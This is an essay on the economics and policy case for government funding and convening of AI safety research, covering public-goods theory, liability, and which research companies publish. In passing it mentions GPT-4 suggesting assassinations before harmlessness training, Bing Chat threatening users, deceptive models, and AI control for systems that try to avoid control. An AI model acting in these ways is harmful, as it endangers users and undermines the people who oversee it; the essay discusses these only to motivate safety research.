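# Government Funding and Coordination of AI Safety Research Alongside the Market

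## The argument and the organisations involved

Under a policy of government funding and coordination of AI safety research, public bodies pay for research into the risks of artificial intelligence and bring companies, researchers and officials together to share information and agree on priorities. Supporters accept that AI companies already fund some safety research, since a model that does what its developer intends is a better product, but they argue that companies fund too little of the basic work that every developer could use.

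Safety research means research to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control involving AI systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts as safety research the study of dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour, training methods that make such behaviour rarer, and procedures for releasing a model safely. Only some safety research is foundational, meaning that it develops general methods or understanding useful to many developers.

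*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives an example of each. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible to users, and then to be harmless. Before the second round of training, the model would help with nearly anything, and a tester posing as an anti-AI radical got it to suggest assassinating named leaders in the field. The harmlessness training dealt with a problem in one product. Mechanistic interpretability is a more general method, in which researchers analyse a trained neural network's weights, the numbers set by training, to reconstruct the procedures the network has learned. This could help to detect whether a system is deceptive, and it would help OpenAI's competitors as much as OpenAI. Whether research is foundational depends more on the project than on the field. OpenAI made GPT-4 harmless with reinforcement learning from human feedback,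 in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Improving that technique in general is also foundational research.

### The premises and the limit

The argument has five premises:

1. Some safety research benefits many people who do not pay for it.
2. Companies therefore spend less on that research than its total benefit would justify.
3. Public money would add to what companies do, and would not merely replace it.
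4. Governments can bring rival companies together in ways that the rivals cannot manage by themselves.
5. Public bodies are able to do both jobs, the paying and the bringing together.

Even if the market underfunds safety research, grants are useless if they only pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Guest and colleagues warn that public money for alignment (getting a system to act as its developer intends) may replace private money wherever safety and usefulness go together, because companies have strong reasons to make their systems more useful. They advise picking the projects that reduce large risks the most for each gain in usefulness. That supports a narrower policy than funding safety research in general.

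The case for convening does not depend on the case for funding. Someone who thinks the market funds plenty of research could still want a government to get competitors to exchange reports of failures. But both funding and convening require competent public bodies, which may not exist in every country.

Even if all five premises hold, funding and convening do not oblige anyone to use the results. A university group may publish a good test for deception, and a developer with a launch date to meet may skip it. Guest and colleagues describe a worse possibility, which they call the "dangerous valley". A developer does not bear all the harm from an accident, so it will release a system that is safe enough for the company but not for everyone else. Research that makes a plainly unsafe system fairly safe can therefore lead to a release that would not otherwise have happened. This argument is reasoning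 from incentives. As a remedy, they propose licensing, which would let a regulator block a release, a power that research funding does not give a government.

Ho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They rate eight things an international body might do on whether each would help ensure that AI is developed and used safely. Setting standards and building expert consensus, which is a form of convening, both get a "yes". Safety research gets a "maybe".

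### Who has made the argument

The core economic argument is older than AI. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, how the lessons of war research could serve the country in peace. Bush answered in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945) that some fields, such as public health, housing and agriculture, matter a great deal to the public but attract too little private money. Industry works under commercial pressure and towards goals it has fixed in advance, so he wrote that basic research "will not receive the attention it requires if left to industry."

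Bush's figures came from the decade before the war. Between 1930 and 1940, industry's spending on research rose from $116 million to $240 million and the government's from $24 million to $69 million, almost all of it on applied work. Spending by universities and colleges, where most basic research took place, rose from $20 million to $31 million, and the endowed research institutes spent less in 1940 than in 1930. Bush concluded that demand for new knowledge was growing faster than the supply. The figures show that applied research grew much faster, but not how much basic research would have been enough. He estimated that an adequate federal programme would cost about $10 million at the outset, rising to perhaps $50 million a year.

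Bush also touched on the other premises. He wanted private sources to keep contributing their share, which is an early form of the worry about replacement. His example of coordination was penicillin. In his account, the drug reached the troops in time because the government supported and coordinated its development without dictating how any laboratory did its part, though he also warned against carrying wartime methods over into peacetime. He was less optimistic about the competence of public bodies. He thought that no existing agency suited the task and that federal hiring rules put the government at a severe handicap in competing for good scientists. He asked for a new agency with stable funds, and five years later Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF).

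Bush's case applies only partly to AI safety. He defined basic research as work done without thought of practical ends, and safety research has a practical end by definition. It is closer to the science he described as usual in government agencies, which pursue practical aims through long and fundamental investigation. The more serious difference is in who uses the results. Bush could leave that to industry because, he wrote, the commercial incentive could be relied upon to turn new knowledge into new products. That assumption is reasonable for a new plastic, but much less so for a safety method that costs money, delays a release and mostly protects strangers.

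Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, applied the argument to AI at the international level. They sketched an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and computing power, get access to models through agreements with leading developers, and recruit people who might not otherwise work on AI safety. They mentioned underfunding in only one sentence of a footnote, which says that safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good (something one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using). They discussed the obstacles at greater length. The project might draw safety researchers away from companies where they work close to the systems they study, and companies might refuse access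 for fear that a participant would copy a model. They left open whether such a project would be the most effective way to do the research.

The most detailed version of the coordinating role comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research by importance and by how far $10 million would go, and then set out what governments could do about the neglected ones. Their useful step was to match each measure to a cause of neglect:

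- Where money is short, governments can make grants.
- Where funders do not know that a gap exists, officials can find the gap, announce it, and set up channels for sharing information with industry.
- Where trained people are scarce, scholarships and research grants for students may help.
- Where researchers cannot get at the models, governments can encourage companies to waive fees or to let outsiders in before release.

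On this view, a grant programme solves only one of several problems, and a government that funds interpretability research without securing access to any models may get little for its money. The evidence behind the list is thin. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and the questions covered research areas, not government, so the case for the coordinating role rests on the authors' own reasoning.

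### What each party holds

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They hold most of what safety researchers need: the models, the computing power for large experiments, and data on how the systems have failed. According to Ho and colleagues, outside researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities through the same online interface that customers use, but interpretability researchers need a model's weights, though not always those of the newest model. Developers guard the weights because their business depends on them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company can gain from understating a model's abilities to meet a regulatory standard, so it has little reason to fund research into hidden abilities. They add that at least Anthropic has done some of this research.

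Researchers at universities and non-profits do not depend on selling a model, and they can do a good deal without the largest systems. The O'Brien report cites research from Stanford and the University of Toronto that used the test results of small models to anticipate new behaviour in bigger ones. It also cites Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory that developed "AI control", a set of plans for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to avoid control. Philanthropists made the original work possible, and Google DeepMind and staff of the UK's AI Security Institute have since endorsed the approach.

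Those philanthropic funders can spend without answering to shareholders or voters. One of them, Open Philanthropy, gave $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks, and in 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas on which it wanted to spend $40 million. This complicates the argument for government funding, because philanthropists may fill some of the gaps that companies leave. O'Brien and colleagues see a special role for the state in projects too large or too slow for other funders, such as securing the AI supply chain.

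AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all kinds of AI. The institutes employ technical staff and get early access to models when companies agree to it, but their budgets are far smaller than the companies'. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) describes the agency's work in the field as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help with good practice, and includes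 no power to compel.

Legislators control the public budget that agencies depend on, and only they, or a regulator acting under their authority, can make a company's promise a legal duty. Legislators are also slow. Five years passed between Bush's report and the founding of the NSF, which would be a very long time in AI. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

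### Paying, convening and requiring

People often speak of government "involvement" or "coordination" as though it were one activity. It covers three:

- **Paying** is giving money, or something worth money such as computing time, for research. The NSF does this when it makes grants, and in NSF's *Super Intelligence* it describes itself as a major federal funder of AI research.
- **Convening** is bringing companies, researchers and officials together to share information, set priorities or agree on conduct, without power to compel them.
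- **Requiring** is imposing a duty with a penalty behind it. The European Union's AI Office does this under the AI Act, with fines for companies that do not comply.

Funding, convening and requiring are easy to confuse because the terms used for them overlap. Vannevar Bush's "coordination" of penicillin included public money. A "standard" may be a guideline that companies are free to ignore, which is what NIST usually publishes, or a condition for selling a product. A policy of coordination alone funds and convenes but places no binding duties on developers, however many standards it produces.

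Washington's actions in 2026 are a fairly pure example of a government convening companies. On 4 August the White House gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the meeting ended in a voluntary framework for government review of models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntarily committing to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the six agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs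 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Direct competitors accepted the same deadline, which is some evidence that governments can bring rivals together, although nobody knows what the companies would have agreed among themselves. An agreement to hire auditors does not fund research, and a signatory that misses the deadline faces no legal penalty under the agreement itself. That may change, since the White House was already considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

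## Why companies underfund research that others can use

The argument's first two premises are that some safety research benefits people who do not pay for it, and that companies therefore do too little of it. Both come from mid-twentieth-century economics. Paul Samuelson supplied the mathematics in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), building on Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian work from the previous 75 years. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow then applied similar reasoning to research.

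### Public goods and spillovers

Samuelson asked how much society should produce of a good that many people use at once. With bread the answer is simple, because only one person can eat a given loaf. Bakers should go on baking until the next loaf costs as much as it is worth to whoever eats it. A street light helps everybody in the street, so its value is what it is worth to all the households added together. Samuelson's condition is that production should continue until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each person) equals the marginal cost (what one more unit costs):

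MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A private buyer compares the cost with only one of the terms on the left, and so stops too early.

The lecture notes *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) include street lights and defence among their examples of public goods. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls the strict definition of a public good "highly restrictive", and research often meets only half of it. Any number of engineers can use the same result without using it up, but the discoverer can exclude them by keeping it secret.

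Research can have large spillovers without being a pure public good. *Reasons for public support of research and development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) describes the usual case, in which one firm finds a better product or process and other firms "free-ride" on the discovery.

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Nelson pointed out that a successful basic research project often has practical value in many fields, while the company that paid for it may work in only a few. A company stops expanding its research when another dollar spent would bring it only a dollar in return. Nelson concluded that if companies do any basic research at all, and public laboratories can do it at the same cost, the country should do more, because companies stop while the total benefit of more research still exceeds its cost. The argument is not conclusive, because basic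 research varies too much for its costs in public and private laboratories to be compared easily.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect too little spending on research. Research is risky, and companies cannot insure against failure because the insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. The discoverer cannot keep all the value, since using a discovery reveals at least some of it and employees carry knowledge to their next job. Information costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand, so any price above the cost of passing it on keeps some people from using it. Arrow also noted that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

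Arrow expected the worst funding shortfall in basic research, whose results serve only as inputs to other research. In his example, an inventor discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason ought to pay the inventor, as should a second inventor who is prompted to test related metals and anyone who benefits from the second inventor's findings. No patent system could track all these payments. A laboratory that learned to find deception in a neural network's weights would face the same problem, because much of the value would lie in what other researchers did next. Arrow concluded that the government, or another body not guided by profit and loss, would have to pay for research. He was much less sure how much it should pay, and hoped at best to estimate future returns from past ones.

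### Five companies and the public

An example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose five AI companies spend a total of R million dollars on safety research and publish all of it, so that everyone benefits from the full amount. Each company gains 10·ln(R) million dollars and the public gains 150·ln(R) million, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, because each doubling of R is worth about $7 million to each company, whether R goes from 5 to 10 or from 100 to 200. One more dollar of research is worth 10/R dollars to each company and 150/R dollars to the public.

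| Who decides | When they stop | Research, R | Companies' net gain if they pay for it all | Everyone's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company separately | 10/R = 1 | 10 | 105 | 451 |
| The five companies jointly | 50/R = 1 | 50 | 146 | 732 |
| Companies and public together | 200/R = 1 | 200 | 65 | 860 |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

When the companies act separately, total research spending stops at $10 million, whichever of them pays. If one company already spends $10 million, the other four have no reason to add anything. A consortium that maximises the companies' combined profit would consider the benefit to all five and spend $50 million. Under Samuelson's condition, which also includes the benefit to the public, the efficient level is $200 million.

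Even perfect coordination among the companies leaves research $150 million short, because the consortium already spends the amount that is best for its members. If they paid for the full $200 million themselves, their combined net gain would fall to $65 million, less than before they cooperated. The public has to fund the rest, and would gain about $208 million from the extra $150 million of research. That assumes the companies keep paying their $50 million once the government starts paying, which they may not.

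The consortium closes only 21 per cent of the gap in research spending but 69 per cent of the gap in net benefit, because the first dollars spent bring the most benefit. The result depends heavily on how much the public stands to gain. If the public gained only 10·ln(R), the best total would be $60 million, and a consortium would fund most of that. Companies would also underfund research if their gains were unequal. If one gained 30·ln(R) and the other four gained 5·ln(R) each, the first would fund $30 million of research and the others would fund nothing.

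### How large the gap is for ordinary research

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured the gap between the private and social returns to research by American companies between 1981 and 2001. One company's research can give other companies ideas, but it can also take away their customers. To separate the two effects, they grouped companies by the fields in which they held patents and, separately, by the markets in which they sold. They then estimated how a company's sales, patents and market value changed with the research of its technological neighbours and with that of its commercial rivals. They used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research to help tell cause from coincidence. They put the private return on extra research at about 21 per cent and the social return at about 55 per cent. Lucking, Bloom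 and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, used more recent data and found a social return about four times the private one.

These ratios are much smaller than the one in the five-company example. When R is 10, the next dollar brings one dollar to the company that spends it and twenty dollars to everyone combined. Even if the public gained nothing, five equal companies that shared everything would produce a ratio of five to one. Companies evidently keep more than a fifth of the benefit of ordinary research, which helps explain why they do so much of it. According to the essay *R&D is a Huge Externality*, American companies spend $463 billion a year on research and development and the public sector spends $138 billion.

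The measured returns may not carry over to AI safety. They are averages over all kinds of commercial research, most of it much closer to a product than interpretability is. They are also based on companies' sales, patents and market value. If a safety method prevents a disaster, that benefit appears in nobody's sales, so the true gap between social and private returns would be larger than the measured one. On the other hand, some safety research improves products, and companies capture a good share of that benefit. Safety research can also help developers build more powerful systems sooner, in which case part of the "social return" might be a harm.

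Not all economists accept the general argument either. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public support for research before presenting the evidence in favour. Competition can also produce too much research, because each company hopes to make a discovery first. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that AI companies' race for market share raises their total research spending while drawing it away from preventing rare catastrophes. He writes that a company gains customers by stopping its chatbot from inventing facts, but gains no reliable competitive advantage by preventing an accident that will probably never happen.

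Trout also expects large spillovers from exploratory safety research, because it produces ideas, which spread to other companies more easily than machines do, and because most of its cost comes before anyone knows whether it will work. He exempts small improvements to established techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. As evidence that safety research as a whole is underfunded, he cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted it to have "more" or "much more" priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included common problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. Informed opinion about priorities is much weaker evidence than an estimated rate of return, and it can't be used to calculate the size of the funding shortfall.

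### Damage that the developer does not pay for

AI companies may also do too little for safety because the damage from an accident falls on strangers. This harm externality is a different problem from a spillover, and it would remain even if a company kept all its research secret and so had no spillovers. Making the company pay for all the damage it caused would lead it to count harm to strangers, but it would still ignore how useful its research could be to competitors.

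In the five-company example, suppose that the public gains from research only through avoided damage, and that courts make the companies pay for all damage in equal shares. Each company now gains 40·ln(R) from research instead of 10·ln(R). Acting separately, the companies spend a total of $40 million, because each still ignores the benefit to the other four. Acting jointly, they spend $200 million, the best amount for society, without any public money. In this example, full liability alone leads to slightly less research spending than coordination alone, and reaching the best amount takes both.

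Full liability is impossible, however, if the damage exceeds the company's worth. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes and works through an example from Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy. In the example, Anthropic, worth $800 billion, releases a model that somebody uses for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims took the whole company, they would be at least $4.2 trillion short. The last few trillion dollars of damage would make no difference to the company, because it would already be bankrupt.

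Baker puts the breaking point lower, at $400 billion, because much of a company's market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, society's expected loss is $500 million and the company's is $40 million. The company would therefore pay at most $40 million to remove a risk that costs society more than twelve times as much.

The gap in spending is smaller than that, because the first precautions are the most effective. In Baker's fuller calculation, each additional $20 million or so of spending cuts the remaining risk by 90%. The company would spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. With the company's level of spending, the expected loss would still be about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which seems to include the company's own spending.) The probability and the rate of improvement are both invented,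 so the calculation shows how a cap on losses weakens the incentive to spend on precautions, but not by how much.

Five trillion dollars is also far more than an ordinary cyberattack costs. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransom payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges. A ransom is only part of an attack's cost, but the gap is still enormous. Developers could pay for the damage from an ordinary attack many times over, so the problem Ball describes arises only with catastrophes.

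Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem even then, although he once argued that it was. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, but that several start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. At the $800 billion in Ball's example, the damage would have to be much larger to cause the same problem. Trout also objects more generally that a company's leaders care about more than its current assets. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If he is right, the race with competitors matters more than the cap on losses.

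### Whether AI safety is a public good

So far "safety" has meant published research. People also use the word for the state of being safe, and for the staff and computers that safety work requires, and these are different kinds of good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep others out:

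- A private good, such as an oil reserve, has both features.
- A common good, such as ocean fish, leaves less for others, but nobody can keep them out.
- A club good, such as a satellite network, serves many members at once and excludes everyone else.
- A public good, such as a stable climate, has neither feature.

Computing power, research funding and skilled people are private goods, since a chip or researcher working on one project is not available for another. The resulting knowledge is often a public good. Blomquist and colleagues also count safe and controllable AI systems as a global public good, because a catastrophe would cross borders and nobody could limit protection from it to paying customers. But the tools for achieving that safety may be excludable. If a company never publishes a method it uses to test its models, the method is a club good that only that company can use.

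Some safety research may also help make AI more powerful, which gives states and companies a reason to keep the results from their competitors, even though sharing them would make everyone's systems safer. Blomquist and colleagues think that some safety work is fairly easy to separate from making AI more powerful, such as testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content. Alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate. A better understanding of a neural network, for example, may help its developer both to control the system and to build a stronger one. This kind of research would be a public good if its results were freely available, but they may not be.

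Blomquist and colleagues also worry about the label's political effects. If people see safety as everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build advanced AI may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies might also invest less in safety research if they had to pay for it and then share it. In their view, the label is a reason for public funding, but developers should still pay for their own precautions.

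The benefits of this research are global, so a national government can free-ride on other governments just as a company can on other companies. A single national programme can therefore correct the companies' underfunding and still be too small. If a government in the five-company example represented a third of the public and counted only the benefits to its own people and the companies, it would want $100 million of research, half the best amount. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh similarly argued that institutions underinvest in reducing the risk of human extinction because much of the benefit goes to other countries and to future generations.

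### The best effort and the weakest

In the five-company example, every dollar adds to a common total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, so the sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest. With a best-shot good, how much everyone gets depends only on the largest contribution.

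A published safety method is a best-shot good. Once somebody has a reliable test for deception, everyone can use it, and four less reliable tests are worth very little. Blomquist and colleagues class advances in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, as best-shot goods. Safe deployment is closer to a weakest-link good. If four developers refuse to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a fifth releases one, the public is still exposed to the danger. The fit is not exact, because two careless developers are probably worse than one, and a careful developer's models may help people defend themselves against a careless developer's.

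People free-ride much more on best-shot goods, such as a discovery, than on weakest-link goods, such as a sea wall. Someone who waits for another laboratory's discovery may get to use it without doing the research, but someone who builds a low stretch of sea wall gets flooded along with everyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with games in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). When players moved one after another, they behaved much as the theory predicted, free-riding least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games. When they chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the best outcome.

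Developers still leave the public's share of the benefit out of their decisions about safe deployment. Suppose each of the five companies spends money on careful deployment and only the lowest amount, m, counts. Each company gains 10·ln(m) and the public gains 150·ln(m). No company will spend more than the least careful one, but each will match the others up to $10 million. A consortium would choose the same figure. The best level for the companies and the public together is $40 million each. Coordination can help the companies reach $10 million, but it gives them no reason to go further. If one company values safety half as much as the others, it stops at $5 million and the other four have no reason to spend more.

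The companies may not even manage that much if they cannot tell what precautions cost their rivals. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link goods when each contributor knows only its own costs. They found several possible outcomes, and even the best was inefficient. AI developers are in a similar position, since outsiders can only guess what a month's delay would cost a company.

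Research money therefore works best on best-shot problems, where everyone benefits if one team succeeds. A funder can look for the strongest teams anywhere. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of projects, while nobody knows which approach will work, and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. For a weakest-link problem, more money for the most careful developer achieves almost nothing. A free, well-tested method may make it cheaper for the least careful developer to improve, but that developer still has to use it.

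### Secrecy, patents and publication

This argument assumes that companies publish their results. If they keep them secret, competitors cannot free-ride, but companies may duplicate one another's research, and knowledge that others could have used is wasted. In the five-company example, each company would then spend $10 million on its own research. Total spending would be $50 million, the same as a consortium would choose, so research budgets alone would not reveal the problem. But each company would have only $10 million worth of results, and the five might well have discovered the same things.

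Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Arrow's point about employees applies strongly to AI because many AI workers are in California, where employers cannot legally stop staff from joining a competitor. Open publication has also long been the custom in the field. Blomquist and colleagues expect most advances to influence general practice eventually, even if intellectual property delays them.

Patents are supposed to solve the problem by letting the owner of a discovery charge others to use it. Nelson originally assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he admitted he had been wrong, because patent offices had granted patents on isolated genes and on an antibody that researchers use to find stem cells. But he thought such patents were harmful. The owner of a patent on something other researchers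 need can shut them out, and some owners had done so. Nelson believed a field advances fastest when many people with different ideas can work from the same science.

Charging a fee for a discovery also deters some people who would have used it. Arrow observed that the more of the value of its knowledge a company captures, the less everyone else uses that knowledge. With a cheaper way to make steel, the result is somewhat higher prices, but with a safety method, the least careful developer may go without it and the public bears the risk. Even a patent doesn't always let an inventor capture the full benefit. Arrow calculated that an inventor who collects royalties can obtain the whole benefit of a modest cost saving, but that a very large saving also lowers prices, and customers keep that part of the benefit. He took this as a tentative sign that markets are biased against major inventions.

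Secrecy and patents thus affect what the problem is more than whether there is one. If companies already do the research and hide the results, the government may get more for its money by paying them to publish, or by arranging an exchange of results, than by paying a university to repeat the work. If nobody does the research, neither measure helps, and someone has to fund it from the start. Nelson later came to think that economists, himself included, had been too quick to treat universities as a remedy for market failure. The economic argument that markets do badly at basic research does not explain why a university would do it well. Nelson preferred universities and public laboratories because they are much more likely than companies to publish everything they find.

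## Which safety research companies pay for and which they leave

Companies have good reason to pay for safety research when they keep much of the benefit. Public money does more good on the rest, so a government has to know which research companies have reason to fund.

### The case that the market provides

The best argument for leaving safety research to the market is that an unsafe model is a bad product. Customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes files or a model that ignores their instructions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives an example of safety research improving products and one of unsafe behavior hurting a company. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its new Bing Chat threatened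 users under the name "Sydney", which a more robust system would not have done.

People who hold this view expect the incentive to grow as models improve. Current training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and that will stop working once a model writes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow. Customers, boards and governments are unlikely to accept a very powerful system if its developer cannot vouch for it. The first company to learn how to control such a system could then sell it while its rivals had to keep theirs in the laboratory.

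Start-ups could supply some of the remaining research. They can sell software that monitors AI agents, blocks jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) or keeps testing a model after release. Sales show whether a product solves a problem somebody has, whereas a grant-funded laboratory can spend years on a question that matters to nobody. A start-up can also approach many investors, while a charity may depend on one or two donors. Companies also sometimes give safety inventions away, as Volvo did when it let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt.

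This argument is good for failures that customers notice, but much less convincing for a failure that happens once in a million uses, or only when a model is powerful enough to get away with it. Businesses also buy safety software to prevent their own losses, not other people's. To win the prize for solving control, a company would have to convince outsiders that its method worked, and outside experts would want to see the method. Rivals could then copy much of it. Keeping the method secret would make it worth more to the company but harder for anyone else to trust.

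### Why the incentives may be weaker in AI

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, examined these incentives. In most industries, customers pay less for dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators impose penalties. If everyone knew how dangerous each product was and its maker paid for all the harm, the maker would spend the right amount on safety. Askell and colleagues thought AI companies had the same incentives, but weaker ones.

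Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any more than airline passengers can judge flight software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures. The developers may not know how safe a model is either, because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company will spend too little on precautions even if it means well.

Lawsuits work badly when the harm is spread widely. If AI-generated text makes people trust everything online a little less, nobody can say which company owes how much to whom. People not yet born cannot sue. Regulators lack the same information that customers lack, and companies can move to another country to avoid strict rules. Askell and colleagues also warned that badly designed rules can make the public less safe.

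Competition makes all this worse if being first is valuable. The first company to sell a new kind of system may win customers who find it hard to switch, and it can hire scarce researchers before its rivals do. Suppose one company saves two months by cutting its testing. Its rivals expect to finish further behind, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in much the same order but with more dangerous products, and all of them would have preferred to keep the tests. Speed is also valuable in the drug industry, but Askell and colleagues thought it most likely has no such race because regulation, lawsuits and customers together set a minimum standard of safety.

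Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis assumes an advantage to being first. Companies that arrive second can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and some research suggests that this is often the better position. If that is true in AI, companies have much less reason to rush. The analysis also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which Askell and colleagues did not believe and described as a kind of worst case.

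They wrote more about the care a company takes with its own products than about its general research. But a company short of time will probably first cut the research that would take longest to produce benefits. Guest and colleagues add that progress on usefulness is easier to see. User reports and standard tests quickly show whether a model has become more helpful, but a reduction in the risk of a rare catastrophe may not show up in any measurement. Companies are therefore likely to pay for research that soon improves a product, prevents embarrassment or satisfies a regulator, and to leave research that is slow, concerns rare dangers or deals with failures that nobody in particular would be blamed for.

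### What companies have published

Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and an online archive of papers for research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in one of 11 areas.

Four areas accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. Of these, 31 were on better ways of learning from human feedback, 19 on mechanistic interpretability, 10 on robustness (reliable behaviour in unusual situations or under attack), and 9 on safety evaluations. Three papers studied power-seeking and three studied honesty. Two were on unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and two on "safety by design", which looks for kinds of AI that are safer from the start than today's neural networks. One was on "model organisms", which are models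 that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. None were on AI control or on safety among multiple AI systems.

The prominence of feedback research fits the market argument, since this work improves the product at once. It is more surprising that interpretability accounted for almost a quarter of the papers, because in theory, spillovers should deter companies from most such foundational research. Delaney and colleagues offer some commercial reasons. Impressive research attracts talented staff, and a company that understands its models may find it easier to improve them or to comply with rules on explaining automated decisions. They also suggest that the explanation may be the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers. Either way, a government should not assume that companies neglect a field just because everyone could use the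 results.

Publications are a poor measure of spending. Companies have good reason to keep research on robustness secret, for example, because it could help attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, help it to comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected three areas to stay neglected:

- Model organisms bring little commercial benefit and some bad publicity. A company that has demonstrated how its models could become deceptive may also find it harder to deny negligence after an accident.
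- Research on safety among multiple AI systems suffers from unclear responsibility. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, each company can blame the others.
- Safety by design takes a long time, and a company would have to move away from the technology on which its products depend.

They expected more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Google DeepMind's later endorsement of AI control fits that forecast.

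The count missed some of Google DeepMind's research on cooperation among AI systems, because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Companies may therefore still be doing research in areas where the count found no papers. The count is also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the newest count by company. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues used an AI model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies produced 383 of these, about 15 per cent of all their papers in the collection, compared with about 12 per cent for the universities,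 so by this measure companies do not neglect safety in general.

The companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. Only 4 per cent of their papers, and 6 per cent of the universities', dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or made-up answers. Made-up answers matter to paying customers, so companies probably study them and keep the results private. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have full records of how people use their models, and that publishing problems could hurt sales. If companies are withholding this research, public access to it is a bigger problem than funding, and grants to universities would not help much without the companies' data.

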